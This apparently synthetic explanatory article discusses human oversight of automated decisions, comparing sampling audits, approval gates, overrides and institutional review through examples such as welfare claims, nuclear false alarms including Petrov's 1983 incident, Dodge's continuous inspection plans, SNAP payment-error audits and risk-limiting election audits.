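# Human oversight of routine and rare high-stakes automated decisions

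## Automated decisions and the ways people control them

Human oversight of automated decisions means having people watch, check, approve or stop the choices machines make. An automated decision is a choice about a case or an action that a machine makes or proposes. Welfare offices use such decisions to grant or refuse claims, banks to block suspicious payments, courts to help decide who stays in jail before trial, and car makers to control braking and steering. Many of these systems apply fixed rules that a programmer wrote years ago, without artificial intelligence.

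The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) polices how European Union institutions use personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as having at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) advised organisations to fit oversight to risk, with formal and fail-safe procedures where the risk to people is high and lighter ones where it is low. Most people would accept this advice, but there is disagreement about what should count as risk, how far a good record of accuracy should relax the controls, and which kind of control works on which kind of decision.

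### A benefits agency and a warning centre

An agency might use a computer program to decide a million welfare claims a year. The program compares each claim with income and residence records, applies the rules, and pays or refuses. A mistaken refusal can hurt a household, but the agency can usually reverse it on appeal and pay the arrears. Such decisions are routine because there are many of them, they resemble one another, and the harm from any one error is small and usually correctable.

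If 2% of the agency's decisions are wrong, it decides 20,000 claims a year wrongly. Caseworkers can estimate this error rate by drawing 1,000 files at random and deciding them afresh, and they can expect to find about 20 mistakes. An error rate is the share of a system's decisions that are wrong, by a stated standard, in a stated population and period. The standard matters because a program may follow the rulebook in 98% of cases and still refuse people whom the law entitles to payment. The population and period matter because a rate measured last year among salaried claimants is a poor guide to this year's rate among self-employed ones.

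Some claims will not fit the program's categories. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system handling a claim in which income records conflict with the declared income, or the claimant has no documents to prove hardship. Such a system should alert an official and, where necessary, hand over the case. The EDPS warns that systems often have no way to do this, and that even a system that detects its own uncertainty may proceed anyway. This kind of sorting is called routing. A rule or a model sorts decisions into those that proceed, those that people sample, and those that wait for a person.

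A missile warning centre is almost the opposite case. Its computers combine signals from satellites and radars, and its officers must judge whether an alarm means an attack. Suppose alarms serious enough to reach the country's leaders come a few times in a decade. Mistaking a false alarm for an attack could start a nuclear war, while missing a real attack could leave the country defenceless. These are rare high-stakes decisions, meaning that they seldom arise and an error would cause large or irreversible harm.

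Missile warning systems gave false alarms during the Cold War. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon registered an object in space as a missile fired from a submarine, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. Five weeks later, data from a training tape simulating a massive Soviet attack entered the computers of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Ten interceptors took off and the crews of about 1,000 missile silos went on alert, according to The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War*. Officers examined the raw satellite data, checked with the early-warning radars, and within minutes found no sign of an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

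In a 1980 memo that the National Security Archive has published, the Defense Department explained that a warning system needs automated parts because missiles fly too fast for people to do the whole job. Defense Secretary Harold Brown, the official in charge of the system, conceded to President Carter that those parts might produce "ambiguous or misleading indications" from time to time, but saw "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer information, in words that Time reprinted. Two false alarms in 1980 had just led bomber crews to start their engines. The department accepted such responses in its memo, saying that the bombers had to go to a higher state of alert on any missile warning, however unlikely. An alarm could thus trigger steps that commanders could reverse, but an irreversible step required a human decision.

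The Crimson's figures also show that the centre made thousands of routine decisions besides the few major ones it faced each decade. Between January 1979 and June 1980, staff held 3,703 routine conferences about what the missile displays showed, or six to seven a day. They held another 148 because the displays seemed to indicate a possible attack. Five times they moved up to a threat assessment conference. The highest step, a missile attack conference, had never been held. The centre could therefore count how often its sensors raised a false alarm, but not how often they would miss a real attack, because there had been none.

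### Levels of automation

Engineers had by then begun to describe how people and computers share such work. The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Later writers usually print its ten levels in a condensed form:

1. The person does everything without help.
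2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, and then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only when its program selects the event for reporting.
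10. It decides and acts alone.

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when no official acts. If nobody at the benefits agency opens a file, a level 5 system leaves the claim undecided, while a level 6 system decides it.

Critics soon noticed that the scale, being a single line, treats every gain for the computer as a loss for the person, while in practice a machine may do much of one part of a job and none of another. Sheridan himself later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels. He and two colleagues reworked them in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divided a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

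The warning centre shows why this helps, because missile warning has no single level of automation. Gathering information is almost wholly automatic there, and so is much of the analysis, but people choose the response. The benefits agency might automate all four functions for grants but, for refusals, stop at a recommendation.

Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They say designers should first consider how a given arrangement affects the performance of the people in it, since automation changes their work as well as taking some of it away. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. Most later disputes concern these last two factors, but the model includes no rule for trading one against the other. Newer scales adapt the idea to other machines. *Levels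 of Autonomy for AI Agents*, for example, ranks AI programs that carry out tasks by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

### In, on and out of the loop

Lawyers, soldiers and politicians more often talk about a "loop", meaning the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. The phrase is old. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traced it to a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. A third category came later. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report against autonomous weapons, contains what have become the standard definitions for robotic weapons, and they carry over to other systems:

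- With a person in the loop, the system cannot act until the person gives a command.
- With a person on the loop, the system acts by itself while the person watches and can override it.
- With the person out of the loop, the system acts without any human input.

The difference between humans "in the loop" and humans "on the loop" is largely speed. In 2020 the commander of NORAD told US senators that the armed forces had to move from the first to the second, so that machines could work fast enough while people kept making the decisions that ethically require a human.

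DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop the "loop" terms altogether, partly because a person's place depends on where one draws the loop, which is a hard objection to answer. For example, adaptive cruise control slows a car when it closes on the vehicle ahead. The driver, who steers and switches the device on and off, is in the loop if the loop is the driving of the car, but on it if the loop is only the control of speed and distance. The same confusion arises with military systems. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that a fighter pilot would direct roughly as a coach calls plays. Some would place that pilot on the loop, but a former NATO secretary general regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of it.

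The labels also leave out how much the person can do. Human Rights Watch allowed for this in 2012 by classing a weapon with very limited supervision as fully autonomous, even if a human was nominally on the loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes levels of involvement using an idea from the theory of computation, a machine that can query an outside "oracle". Here the person is the oracle. In "trivial monitoring", the person can stop the machine but cannot otherwise change its result. In "endpoint action", the machine does its work, queries the person once and adopts the answer as its output. In "involved interaction", the machine can query the person repeatedly, with no limit fixed in advance, and the answers can change the result.

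Chiodo and colleagues give the example of a route planner. A driver may accept or reject a single route, choose among several, or answer a series of questions that could end in advice to take the train. They think the most involved arrangement has the greatest potential for safety but makes the process harder to predict and explain. The false alarm of November 1979 lends this view some support, because the officers could consult the sensors behind the computer's warning as well as accept or reject it.

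### Gates, overrides and audits

Sorting controls by timing is more reliable than sorting them by a person's position around a loop. An approval gate comes before a decision takes effect, and the system must stop until a person consents to the particular action. An override comes while the decision is taking effect or afterwards, when a person reverses, alters or stops what the system has decided or is doing. A sampling audit comes later still, when people check a random sample of many past decisions to estimate and limit the overall error rate. In all three, the reviewer is the person who checks, approves or overrides.

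At the benefits agency, requiring a caseworker to sign every refusal is an approval gate. When an official restores a payment after a complaint, that is an override. When a team decides 1,000 random files afresh each month, that is a sampling audit. These controls take very different amounts of staff time. If a careful look at a file takes ten minutes, a gate on all million claims would take about 167,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 100 full-time staff. The monthly audit would take 2,000 hours a year, a little more than one person's working year.

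Gates, overrides and audits also differ in what they achieve. A gate can save an individual claimant from a mistake if the caseworker notices it. An override can do the same, but only if somebody notices in time and has the power to act. An audit helps only the few claimants whose files are sampled, but the agency can use it to judge whether its program is fit to keep making decisions. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. That is plainly right for a missile alarm, since no audit can undo a launch, but it is less obvious for a million claims that officials can reopen.

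A fourth form of control is institutional review, which examines the organisation. In June 1980, after the false alerts, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate the warning system. *Report on Recent False Alerts* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gave the committee findings and recommendations that October. Institutional review can address matters that reviewers of single decisions don't control, such as who runs the system, how they test it and whether it should exist.

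### What "high-stakes" runs together

People call a decision high-stakes for several different reasons. The loss may be large or irreversible. The decision may come up too rarely for anyone to have practice making it, or too fast for anyone to have time to think. People may also not know how often the system gets it wrong. The missile alarm is a vivid example because it has all of these features, but it is misleading because other high-stakes decisions have only some of them.

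| Decision | Size of loss | Can people undo it? | How often | Time to act | Knowledge of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits claim | Modest, for one household | Usually, on appeal | A million a year | Days or weeks | Good, if the agency audits |
| Missile alarm | Possibly millions of lives | Not after a launch | A few a decade | Minutes | Partial for false alarms, none for missed attacks |
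| Machine count of an election | Control of a government | Until the result is final, if the paper ballots survive | Every few years, with millions of ballots each time | Days | Good, if officials recount a sample by hand |
| New chatbot feature | Small for most answers | Usually | Often, but only after release | Seconds | Poor at first |

An election count is high-stakes, but sampling suits it well because it consists of millions of small readings that officials can check against paper. A company can reasonably release a new chatbot feature to a small group and learn from the mistakes, even if the feature has no track record. Speed is a separate constraint, because when a car must brake within a fraction of a second, nobody has time to approve the decision first, however grave the danger.

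Frequent small losses can also add up to a large one. If the agency's 20,000 errors are all refusals that cost a household 300 euros each, they total 6 million euros, and a single faulty rule may have caused all of them. AI safety researchers have a formal definition of low stakes that also distinguishes one decision from many, since it requires that no small number of decisions matter much.

Canada's government has tried to put some of these properties on a scale. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has four levels of impact, from effects that are "reversible and brief" to "irreversible and perpetual". Before the summer of 2025, the directive allowed systems at the two lower levels to decide without direct human involvement but required a human to make the final decision at the two higher levels. The government amended the directive on 24 June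 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, and human involvement still increases with the level.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* determines the level with a questionnaire, in which 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points. Up to 52 of these points come from questions about impact, including its reversibility and duration, and up to 55 from questions about the data the system uses. A department that scores at least 80% on a further set of questions about precautions may take 15% off its risk score. For example, this reduction moves a project with 95 points from 56% of the maximum, in the third level, to 48%, in the second.

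The Canadian scheme separates size, reversibility and duration. Its four levels do not depend on how well a department knows its system's error rate. Departments must monitor outcomes at every level, but a long record of good outcomes does not by itself move a system down a level. Much of the dispute over oversight is about whether it should. Those who think it should have in mind a well-characterised error rate, which means that auditors have checked enough recent, representative cases to bound the rate below a chosen limit. The benefits agency may be able to establish such a rate, but the warning centre cannot do so for the error it fears most.

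### Four positions and five questions

There are four positions on how people should control automated decisions, each based on a different mechanism. The first is that organisations should measure errors and check samples, because an hour spent on a random audit protects more people than an hour spent reviewing one more file. The second is that a person should approve every consequential action in advance, because good average performance does not make up for a catastrophe. Supporters of override rights would let systems act while people watch and can step in, because delay also does harm and most actions need no correction. Supporters of institutional review would focus on the body that buys, runs and answers for the system rather than on single decisions, because a reviewer at the end of the process cannot repair a bad scheme.

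Many people hold more than one of these views, depending on the system in front of them. They part on five questions:

- When does anyone know an error rate well enough to rely on it, given that both the cases and the system change?
- Can people, or the systems themselves, recognise a high-stakes decision before it happens, so that routing sends it to a person?
- Do reviewers catch errors that they almost never see?
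- When people override a machine, do the decisions get better or worse?
- Do some decisions need a human even if the machine makes fewer mistakes?

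## The case for measuring errors and checking samples

Supporters of measurement argue that a reviewer achieves little by checking files one by one. If 2% of the benefits agency's decisions are wrong and a careful check takes ten minutes, even a caseworker who misses nothing must check 50 files on average, which takes more than eight hours, to find one mistake. An audit of 1,000 random files takes 167 hours. Suppose the auditors find 20 mistakes and trace five of them to one badly written rule about maternity pay. That rule is probably causing about 5,000 wrong decisions a year. If a programmer corrects it, the audit will have taken about two minutes for each wrong decision prevented in a year.

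This arithmetic works only if mistakes share causes. They often do when a program makes the decisions, because it applies the same faulty rule to every claim the rule covers, whereas a hundred clerks make more varied mistakes. On this view, the agency should control its error rate and let most decisions through without individual review. Reviewing every case is costly and can also make treatment less consistent, since two caseworkers may decide the same file differently. The argument applies where there are many cases and someone can establish afterwards whether a decision was right.

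### Clinicians against formulas

The classic evidence comparing human judgement with formulas comes from psychology. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked which of two methods better forecasts outcomes such as whether a prisoner will break parole or a student will do well. He distinguished the facts about a person from the method of combining them. A clinician combines the facts informally, by judgement, while an actuary looks up how often people with the same recorded facts had the outcome in the past.

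According to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, actuarial forecasts were about as good as clinicians' or better in all but one of the 16 to 20 relevant studies, the number depending on how strictly they were chosen. In one study, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 students by putting their school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, used the same two numbers plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview. The equation's forecasts correlated 0.45 with the men's actual grades, and the counsellors' forecasts 0.35. For the women, the figures were 0.70 and 0.69. The differences were not statistically significant, so the clerk had matched the counsellors at a fraction of the cost.

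In another study, three skilled readers of case interviews tried to forecast which clients would make progress. Their forecasts did not predict progress and did not agree with one another. But a crude formula that combined the readers' own ratings of more specific factors did predict it.

The earliest study Meehl found concerned parole in Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each man one point for each of 21 favourable facts, such as having held a job. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared the points with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. In Meehl's summary, the psychiatrists were right slightly more often when they predicted success (85% and 80%, against 76% for the points)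 but less often when they predicted failure (30% and 51%, against 69%). The psychiatrists could also leave out doubtful cases. Recht gives different figures for the points, 86% for success and 51% for failure, which make them at least as accurate as either psychiatrist on both kinds of prediction.

Meehl was cautious about generalising this result, because nearly all the studies concerned success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and he knew little about how skilled the clinicians were. Later evidence is much broader. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The advantage held across tasks,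 types of judge and levels of experience. Clinicians did relatively worse when the data included interviews, where one might expect them to do well. Recht also cites a 2006 review of 48 predictions, in which statistical methods were more accurate in 52%, clinicians were more accurate in 10%, and the rest were close.

This evidence is strong but only indirectly relevant to human oversight. The studies compare a person's forecast with a formula's, but a caseworker who checks a program's output does a different job. Many welfare decisions also involve no forecast. Recht notes that a tax credit depends on fixed thresholds for income and expenses, which a computer can apply without any statistics about past cases. For such decisions, the agency has to compare how often the program and the clerks misapply the law, and only an audit can supply those figures.

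### Why averages favour the rule

Recht, a computer scientist, thinks the result of Meehl's contest follows almost by definition from the way people score it. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. If the score is the share of correct predictions, the best policy is to predict that nobody will reoffend, which is right 70 times. A parole officer who picks 30 of them on a hunch unrelated to who will reoffend will be right about 58 times. If the score instead penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, the best prediction is 30% for everybody.

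Let *r* be the share of a group for whom an event happens, and let *S(a, y)* be the score for predicting *a* when the outcome is *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The group's average score is *r S(a, 1) + (1 − r) S(a, 0)*. Once people have agreed on *S*, the best *a* depends only on *r*, and past cases are the natural guide to *r* as long as the future resembles the past. The overall average is a weighted sum of these group averages, so the best policy is to make the best prediction for each group. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because the choice of measure determines the best action.

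A clinician may object that a prisoner differs from the others in a way the record omits. Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes notice such things, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular filmgoer at home. He proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they claim to have noticed something, and ignoring them if the table still does better.

Recht accepts the result, but only under Meehl's conditions:

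- The question has a small set of possible answers, such as release or detain.
- The person and the rule get the same data, in a form a machine can read.
- Everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score over many cases.

Meehl himself thought clinical expertise was indispensable outside these limits. Even within them, a rule can perform badly if it uses uninformative data or becomes outdated. Technology companies constantly retrain their systems to keep them current, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades. Recht also warns that people who work with such rules lose expertise by deferring to software, tire of entering data into it, and grow complacent. Rules can also take away a doctor's or judge's discretion to consider benefits that the score leaves out. People affected by a decision care more about their own case than about the average result.

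These warnings matter more for some uses than others. A welfare office must already treat like cases alike and account for its totals, so judging its program by averages suits much of its work. This works less well if the average omits something important, such as how long a refused family goes without money. Auditors can add that to the score, but only if someone thinks to include it.

### How a sampling audit works

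After the auditors settle the standard, population and period for the error rate, they draw files at random from a complete list. Every decision, including grants that nobody has questioned, must have a known chance of selection.

Next the auditors decide each file again from scratch, ideally without seeing the program's answer, because a reviewer who starts from that answer may just confirm it. They may also need better evidence than the program had. If a claimant left a second job off the form, auditors who read only that form will arrive at the same wrong payment.

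The auditors then weigh the mistakes by how much money each one cost the household. Suppose that, of 20 mistakes in 1,000 files, 15 are underpayments of 20 euros and five are wrongful refusals that cost 300 euros each. The error rate is 2%, and the households in the sample have lost 1,800 euros, of which 1,500 comes from the refusals. Across a million claims the loss would be about 1.8 million euros. An agency that tracked only the number of mistakes could fix all the small underpayments and report a fall of three-quarters in its error rate, while most of the loss remained.

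Finally, the agency should decide in advance what action each result will trigger. *Acceptance sampling*, a method that the US military first used to check equipment on delivery, sets two limits for this purpose. As *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) describes it, an inspector accepts a batch if the sample has fewer errors than the lower limit and rejects it if the sample has more than the upper limit. In one version, a result between the limits leads to a second sample. The benefits agency could let its program continue if a sample of 1,000 files contains 20 mistakes or fewer, suspend automatic refusals if it contains more than 35, and otherwise draw 1,000 more files. The limits have to allow for chance variation in the sample, which statisticians express as confidence bounds.

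### Why flagged and appealed cases mislead

Most organisations already review some decisions, usually those that a computer flagged or a customer complained about. These reviews can correct many mistakes, but they cannot establish the overall error rate. Suppose the agency's program flags 50,000 of its million claims as doubtful, and caseworkers find that 5,000 of these are wrong. That is 10% of the flagged claims and 0.5% of all claims, but nobody has checked the other 950,000. Based on these reviews alone, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.5%, if all the unchecked claims are right, to 95.5%, if all of them are wrong.

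Appeals don't measure errors reliably either. Claimants who were paid too much have little reason to appeal, and those who were paid too little may not know it or may lack the energy to appeal. A fall in appeals could mean that decisions have improved or that the appeal form has become harder to fill in. Banks that investigate only the payments their fraud software blocks can similarly miss the fraud it lets through.

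Flags can still make an audit more efficient. The auditors could draw 500 files at random from the flagged claims and 500 from the rest. If they find 50 mistakes in the first set and eight in the second, the pooled error rate of 5.8% is far too high, because flagged claims make up half the sample but only 5% of all claims. Weighting each group's rate by its share of all claims gives 5% of 10% plus 95% of 1.6%, or about 2%.

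Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this method on language models, grouping each model's answers by the confidence it reported in them. The models were often badly overconfident, but this did not spoil the estimates, because the method uses confidence only to sort the answers. One model answered 80.5% of the questions correctly. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in estimating that figure was 2.5 percentage points when groups were sampled in proportion to their size, and 4.6 points when the same number of answers was drawn from each group.

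Choi and colleagues found that using another AI model as a judge seldom saved human work, because people must first check enough of its verdicts to correct for its mistakes. On a set of text questions, only six of 56 pairings of a model with a judge would need fewer human checks than a plain random audit, even under favourable assumptions. On questions with images, none would. A judge that approves nearly everything will look accurate when most answers are right, but it will be useless for finding the wrong ones.

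### Dodge's continuous plan

A monthly audit can come too late if a program starts to fail on the second day of the month. Harold Dodge, who worked on quality control in the Bell Telephone system, published a plan in 1943 for checking goods as they come off a production line, and it works equally well for decisions. An inspector checks every item until *i* in a row are free of errors, then checks only a fraction *f*, chosen at random, and returns to checking every item at the first error. Every error found is corrected. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes the plan and later ones based on it.

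One can work out how much checking this requires. Let *p* be the error rate and *q* = 1 − *p* the chance that an item is right. While the inspector is sampling, each item has a chance *f* of selection and a chance *p* of being wrong, so it ends the sampling phase with probability *fp*. The average length of that phase is therefore

*v* = 1/(*fp*).

While the inspector is checking everything, each attempt at a clean run succeeds with probability *q^i*, and each failed attempt ends in exactly one error. The average number of errors before success is (1 − *q^i*)/*q^i*. Since errors turn up once in every 1/*p* items, the average length of the full-checking phase is

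*u* = (1 − *q^i*)/(*p q^i*).

The inspector checks all *u* items in one phase and a fraction *f* of the *v* items in the other. The share checked overall is (*u* + *fv*)/(*u* + *v*). With *i* = 100 and *f* = 5%, the plan gives these results:

| Error rate before checking | Average run of full checking | Average run of sampling | Share of cases checked | Error rate after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
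| 0.5% | 130 cases | 4,000 cases | 8% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 173 cases | 2,000 cases | 13% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 327 cases | 1,000 cases | 28% | 1.4% |
| 2.5% | 463 cases | 800 cases | 40% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 3,358 cases | 400 cases | 90% | 0.5% |

The amount of checking thus rises with the error rate, even if nobody knows that rate beforehand. The last column peaks at about 1.5%, which Dodge called the average outgoing quality limit. Fewer errors remain on either side of the peak because a worse system triggers so much more checking and a better one makes fewer errors to begin with.

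At the benefits agency, a program with a 1% error rate would need about 126,000 checks a year, the work of roughly 13 full-time staff. If the rate rose to 5%, it would need about 900,000 checks and 90 staff. No agency keeps 77 trained caseworkers in reserve, so this one would have to hold claims in a queue or suspend the program. The plan also works poorly when a system is moderately bad. At a 2% error rate, staff would check 284,000 files and still leave 14,300 of the 20,000 mistakes uncorrected. The plan is most useful for detecting a sudden rise in errors. If the rate jumped to 20%, an inspector sampling 5% of cases would have a 90% chance of finding a mistake within about 230 cases, a small part of one day's claims.

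All these figures assume that the inspector spots every error in the files checked and that the error rate is stable. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit if the error rate varies, but with the same *i* and *f* the limit rises from Dodge's 1.5% to about 16%. The worst case is an opponent who knows which phase the inspector is in and sends only good cases during full checking and only bad ones during sampling. Each cycle then consists of 100 good cases followed by an average of 20 bad ones, of which the inspector catches only the last, so 19 wrong cases in 120 get through. Statisticians have criticised this worst case as hardly realistic for a factory. It is more realistic for an agency facing organised fraudsters, if they can find out when checks are light.

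Other plans keep to a fixed limit even when the error rate changes. By 1948 the US Census Bureau was using one to control clerical mistakes in coding forms and punching cards. Girshick (1948) describes it in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*. A checker takes one item at random from each successive block until a set number of errors has been found. If that happens too soon, staff check the next stretch of work in full. If the checker samples one item from each block of 20, and staff do a full check whenever five errors turn up in fewer than 475 sampled items, at most 1% of the work will be wrong in the long run. Girshick pointed out that quality could still vary widely around this average. A national agency might stay within its limit while one town got a month of bad decisions.

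Practitioners have adjusted Dodge's plan in several ways. Returning to full checking after a single error disrupts the inspectors' work, so a 1951 version requires it only if a second error follows soon after the first. A US military standard, in a copy hosted by emilspec, requires full checking to restart even without an error if production stops for more than three operating days or the product's configuration changes. A software update would be a comparable change for automated decisions.

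ABARES's *An analytical framework for the design and analysis of continuous sampling plans* describes a plan used at Australia's border, under which importers who consistently meet biosecurity rules can qualify for lighter checks. Officials used to credit importers for passing document checks as well as inspections of their goods. Under a change that the Freight & Trade Alliance, a trade body, described to its members, only inspections will count. The same caution would apply to a program that earned lighter checks because its paperwork was in order.

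### Food assistance in the United States

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food, is audited by sampling, with money at stake. Every month each state draws a random sample of households on benefits. State auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and gather new information, then work out what each household should have received. If the amount paid differs from this by more than a threshold, which was $56 in fiscal year 2024, they count the difference as an error. The state's payment error rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits, so the two do not cancel out.

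In 2025, Congress tied a financial penalty to this rate. From October 2027, a state whose rate is 6% or more must pay at least 5% of the cost of its benefits, as Chohlas-Wood (2026) explains in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. This could cost some states hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more.

States can lower the error rate by having experienced staff double-check cases before paying, but they lack the resources to double-check them all. Chohlas-Wood used audit records from past years to simulate three ways of choosing which cases to check. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search the riskiest ones. In the second, a language model reads each file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. The third combines the two methods. Reviewers check the flags first, in order of risk,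 and then search unflagged cases.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below 6%, risk ranking 25, and AI flags alone 19. Where both the combined method and risk ranking succeeded, risk ranking typically cost about seven times as much. AI flags alone did less well because many errors leave no trace in the file, such as when an applicant never mentions a job. In California the flags quickly brought the rate below 6%, but in Massachusetts the detectable errors ran out before the rate fell that far.

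The cost advantage depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of flags would be genuine, that reviewers would correct 80% of the genuine ones, and that checking each flag would take five minutes. A reviewer would therefore correct an error in 64% of flag checks. An ordinary check of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes in the simulation and succeeds half the time when there is an error, but usually there is none. The ranking of the methods stayed the same under many changes to these numbers, but Chohlas-Wood calls it an open question whether AI can find SNAP errors reliably enough.

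In these schemes, the reviews before payment are approval gates on selected cases, and the random audit measures whether they work. A state could not judge its AI flags by counting the errors reviewers confirm, because that count leaves out errors the AI did not flag. The monthly sample includes both flagged and unflagged errors.

SNAP also shows how a measure can distort the work it measures. The audit samples only households that receive benefits, so the payment error rate misses families that an office wrongly turned away. An official who fears the penalty has a reason to demand more documents and refuse doubtful claims. Some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme. Near the 6% threshold, chance in the sampling could decide whether a state pays nothing or 5% of its benefits.

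### Recounting a sample of votes

A risk-limiting audit uses sampling to check a high-stakes decision, the result of an election. After machines count the ballots, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by eye. They continue until the sample strongly supports the announced winner or they have counted every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner, whether the error came from a software fault, a misprinted ballot or a hacker. Colorado ran the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017.

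In a simple version, two candidates stand, the machines count 55% of the votes for the announced winner, and the risk limit is 10%. The auditors start with the number 1. They multiply it by 1.1 (55% divided by 50%) for each sampled ballot that favours the announced winner, and by 0.9 (45% divided by 50%) for each that favours the loser. They stop when the number reaches 10. If the vote was a tie, the two multipliers average 1, so the number does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 10 is at most one in ten. If the announced winner actually lost, the chance is smaller still.

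If the machines were right, this takes about 470 ballots on average, whether the electorate is a city or a nation. The number depends mostly on the margin. If the winner had 50.5% of the votes, auditors need about 46,000 ballots. In 2020 Georgia's officials counted all of the roughly five million presidential ballots by hand because Joe Biden led Donald Trump by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

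These audits depend on paper ballots that officials have kept secure, because people can read them without trusting the machine. Where people vote on a screen with no paper record, an auditor can only retrieve the same total from the machine again.

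## The case for human approval before consequential actions

Supporters of approval gates have in mind actions such as missile launches, where people cannot undo an error and have too few cases to learn from. The only useful check on such an action comes before it happens. Officials can check an election count afterward, by contrast, because they keep the paper ballots.

The evidence in favour of formulas is based on average scores over many similar cases, so it does not settle whether a human should approve a decision that a government makes only once, such as whether to launch.

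A human reviewer can stop an action but cannot start one, so requiring approval can prevent disasters even if people are not better judges than machines. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 irreversible actions, ten of which would be disasters. A reviewer who catches half the disasters leaves five, while one who catches none leaves ten, as many as there would be without review. The worst a reviewer can do is waste time and refuse good actions. The case for requiring approval is therefore strongest when doing nothing is safe, as it usually is when a program is about to delete a database, and weaker when doing nothing is dangerous. A commander who dismisses a real attack, for example, may lose the means to respond.

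### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow. His job was to validate warnings from the satellites that watched American missile fields. A siren went off and the word "launch" lit up on a red screen. Four more alarms followed, and the message changed to "missile strike", as Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

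The protocol required the duty officer to go by the computer readouts, but Petrov had several reasons to doubt them. Radar operators told him they had registered no missiles. Soviet ground radar could detect missiles only well after launch, so this proved little at first, but Petrov considered radar more reliable than the satellites, according to an Associated Press interview in the Macau Daily Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). He also found the alert suspiciously strong and clear, given that it had to pass 28 or 29 checks. And he believed the United States would start a war with a massive strike, so an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him, as Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) recount in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. He reported a malfunction, and 23 minutes later nothing had exploded.

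Forden and colleagues think the cause was sunlight on high clouds above a missile base in Montana. Soviet engineers had chosen a grazing view of the missile fields to keep natural light out of the sensors. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that sunlight reflected off the clouds resembled the hot gas behind a missile. As more clouds caught the light, the system counted more launches. All five alarms came from the same error, but the computers treated each new one as additional evidence.

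It is unclear how much Petrov's decision mattered. The BBC reports that Soviet protocol called for retaliation. But Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on the country's nuclear forces, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars to confirm an attack in any case. Petrov's centre also forwarded its validated warnings to a higher command centre, so he was not the last check before a launch.

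The episode is good evidence that a person can catch an error that has passed all of a machine's own checks, but poor evidence of how often people do. Petrov put his own confidence at 50-50. He also thought his colleagues, professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would have raised the alarm.

### How much an alarm proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why Petrov could not find the answer in the alarm itself. Let *a* be the chance of an attack on a given night, before any alarm. Let *d* be the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance that it raises an alarm on a night without one. Then the chance that an alarm is real is

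*ad* / (*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

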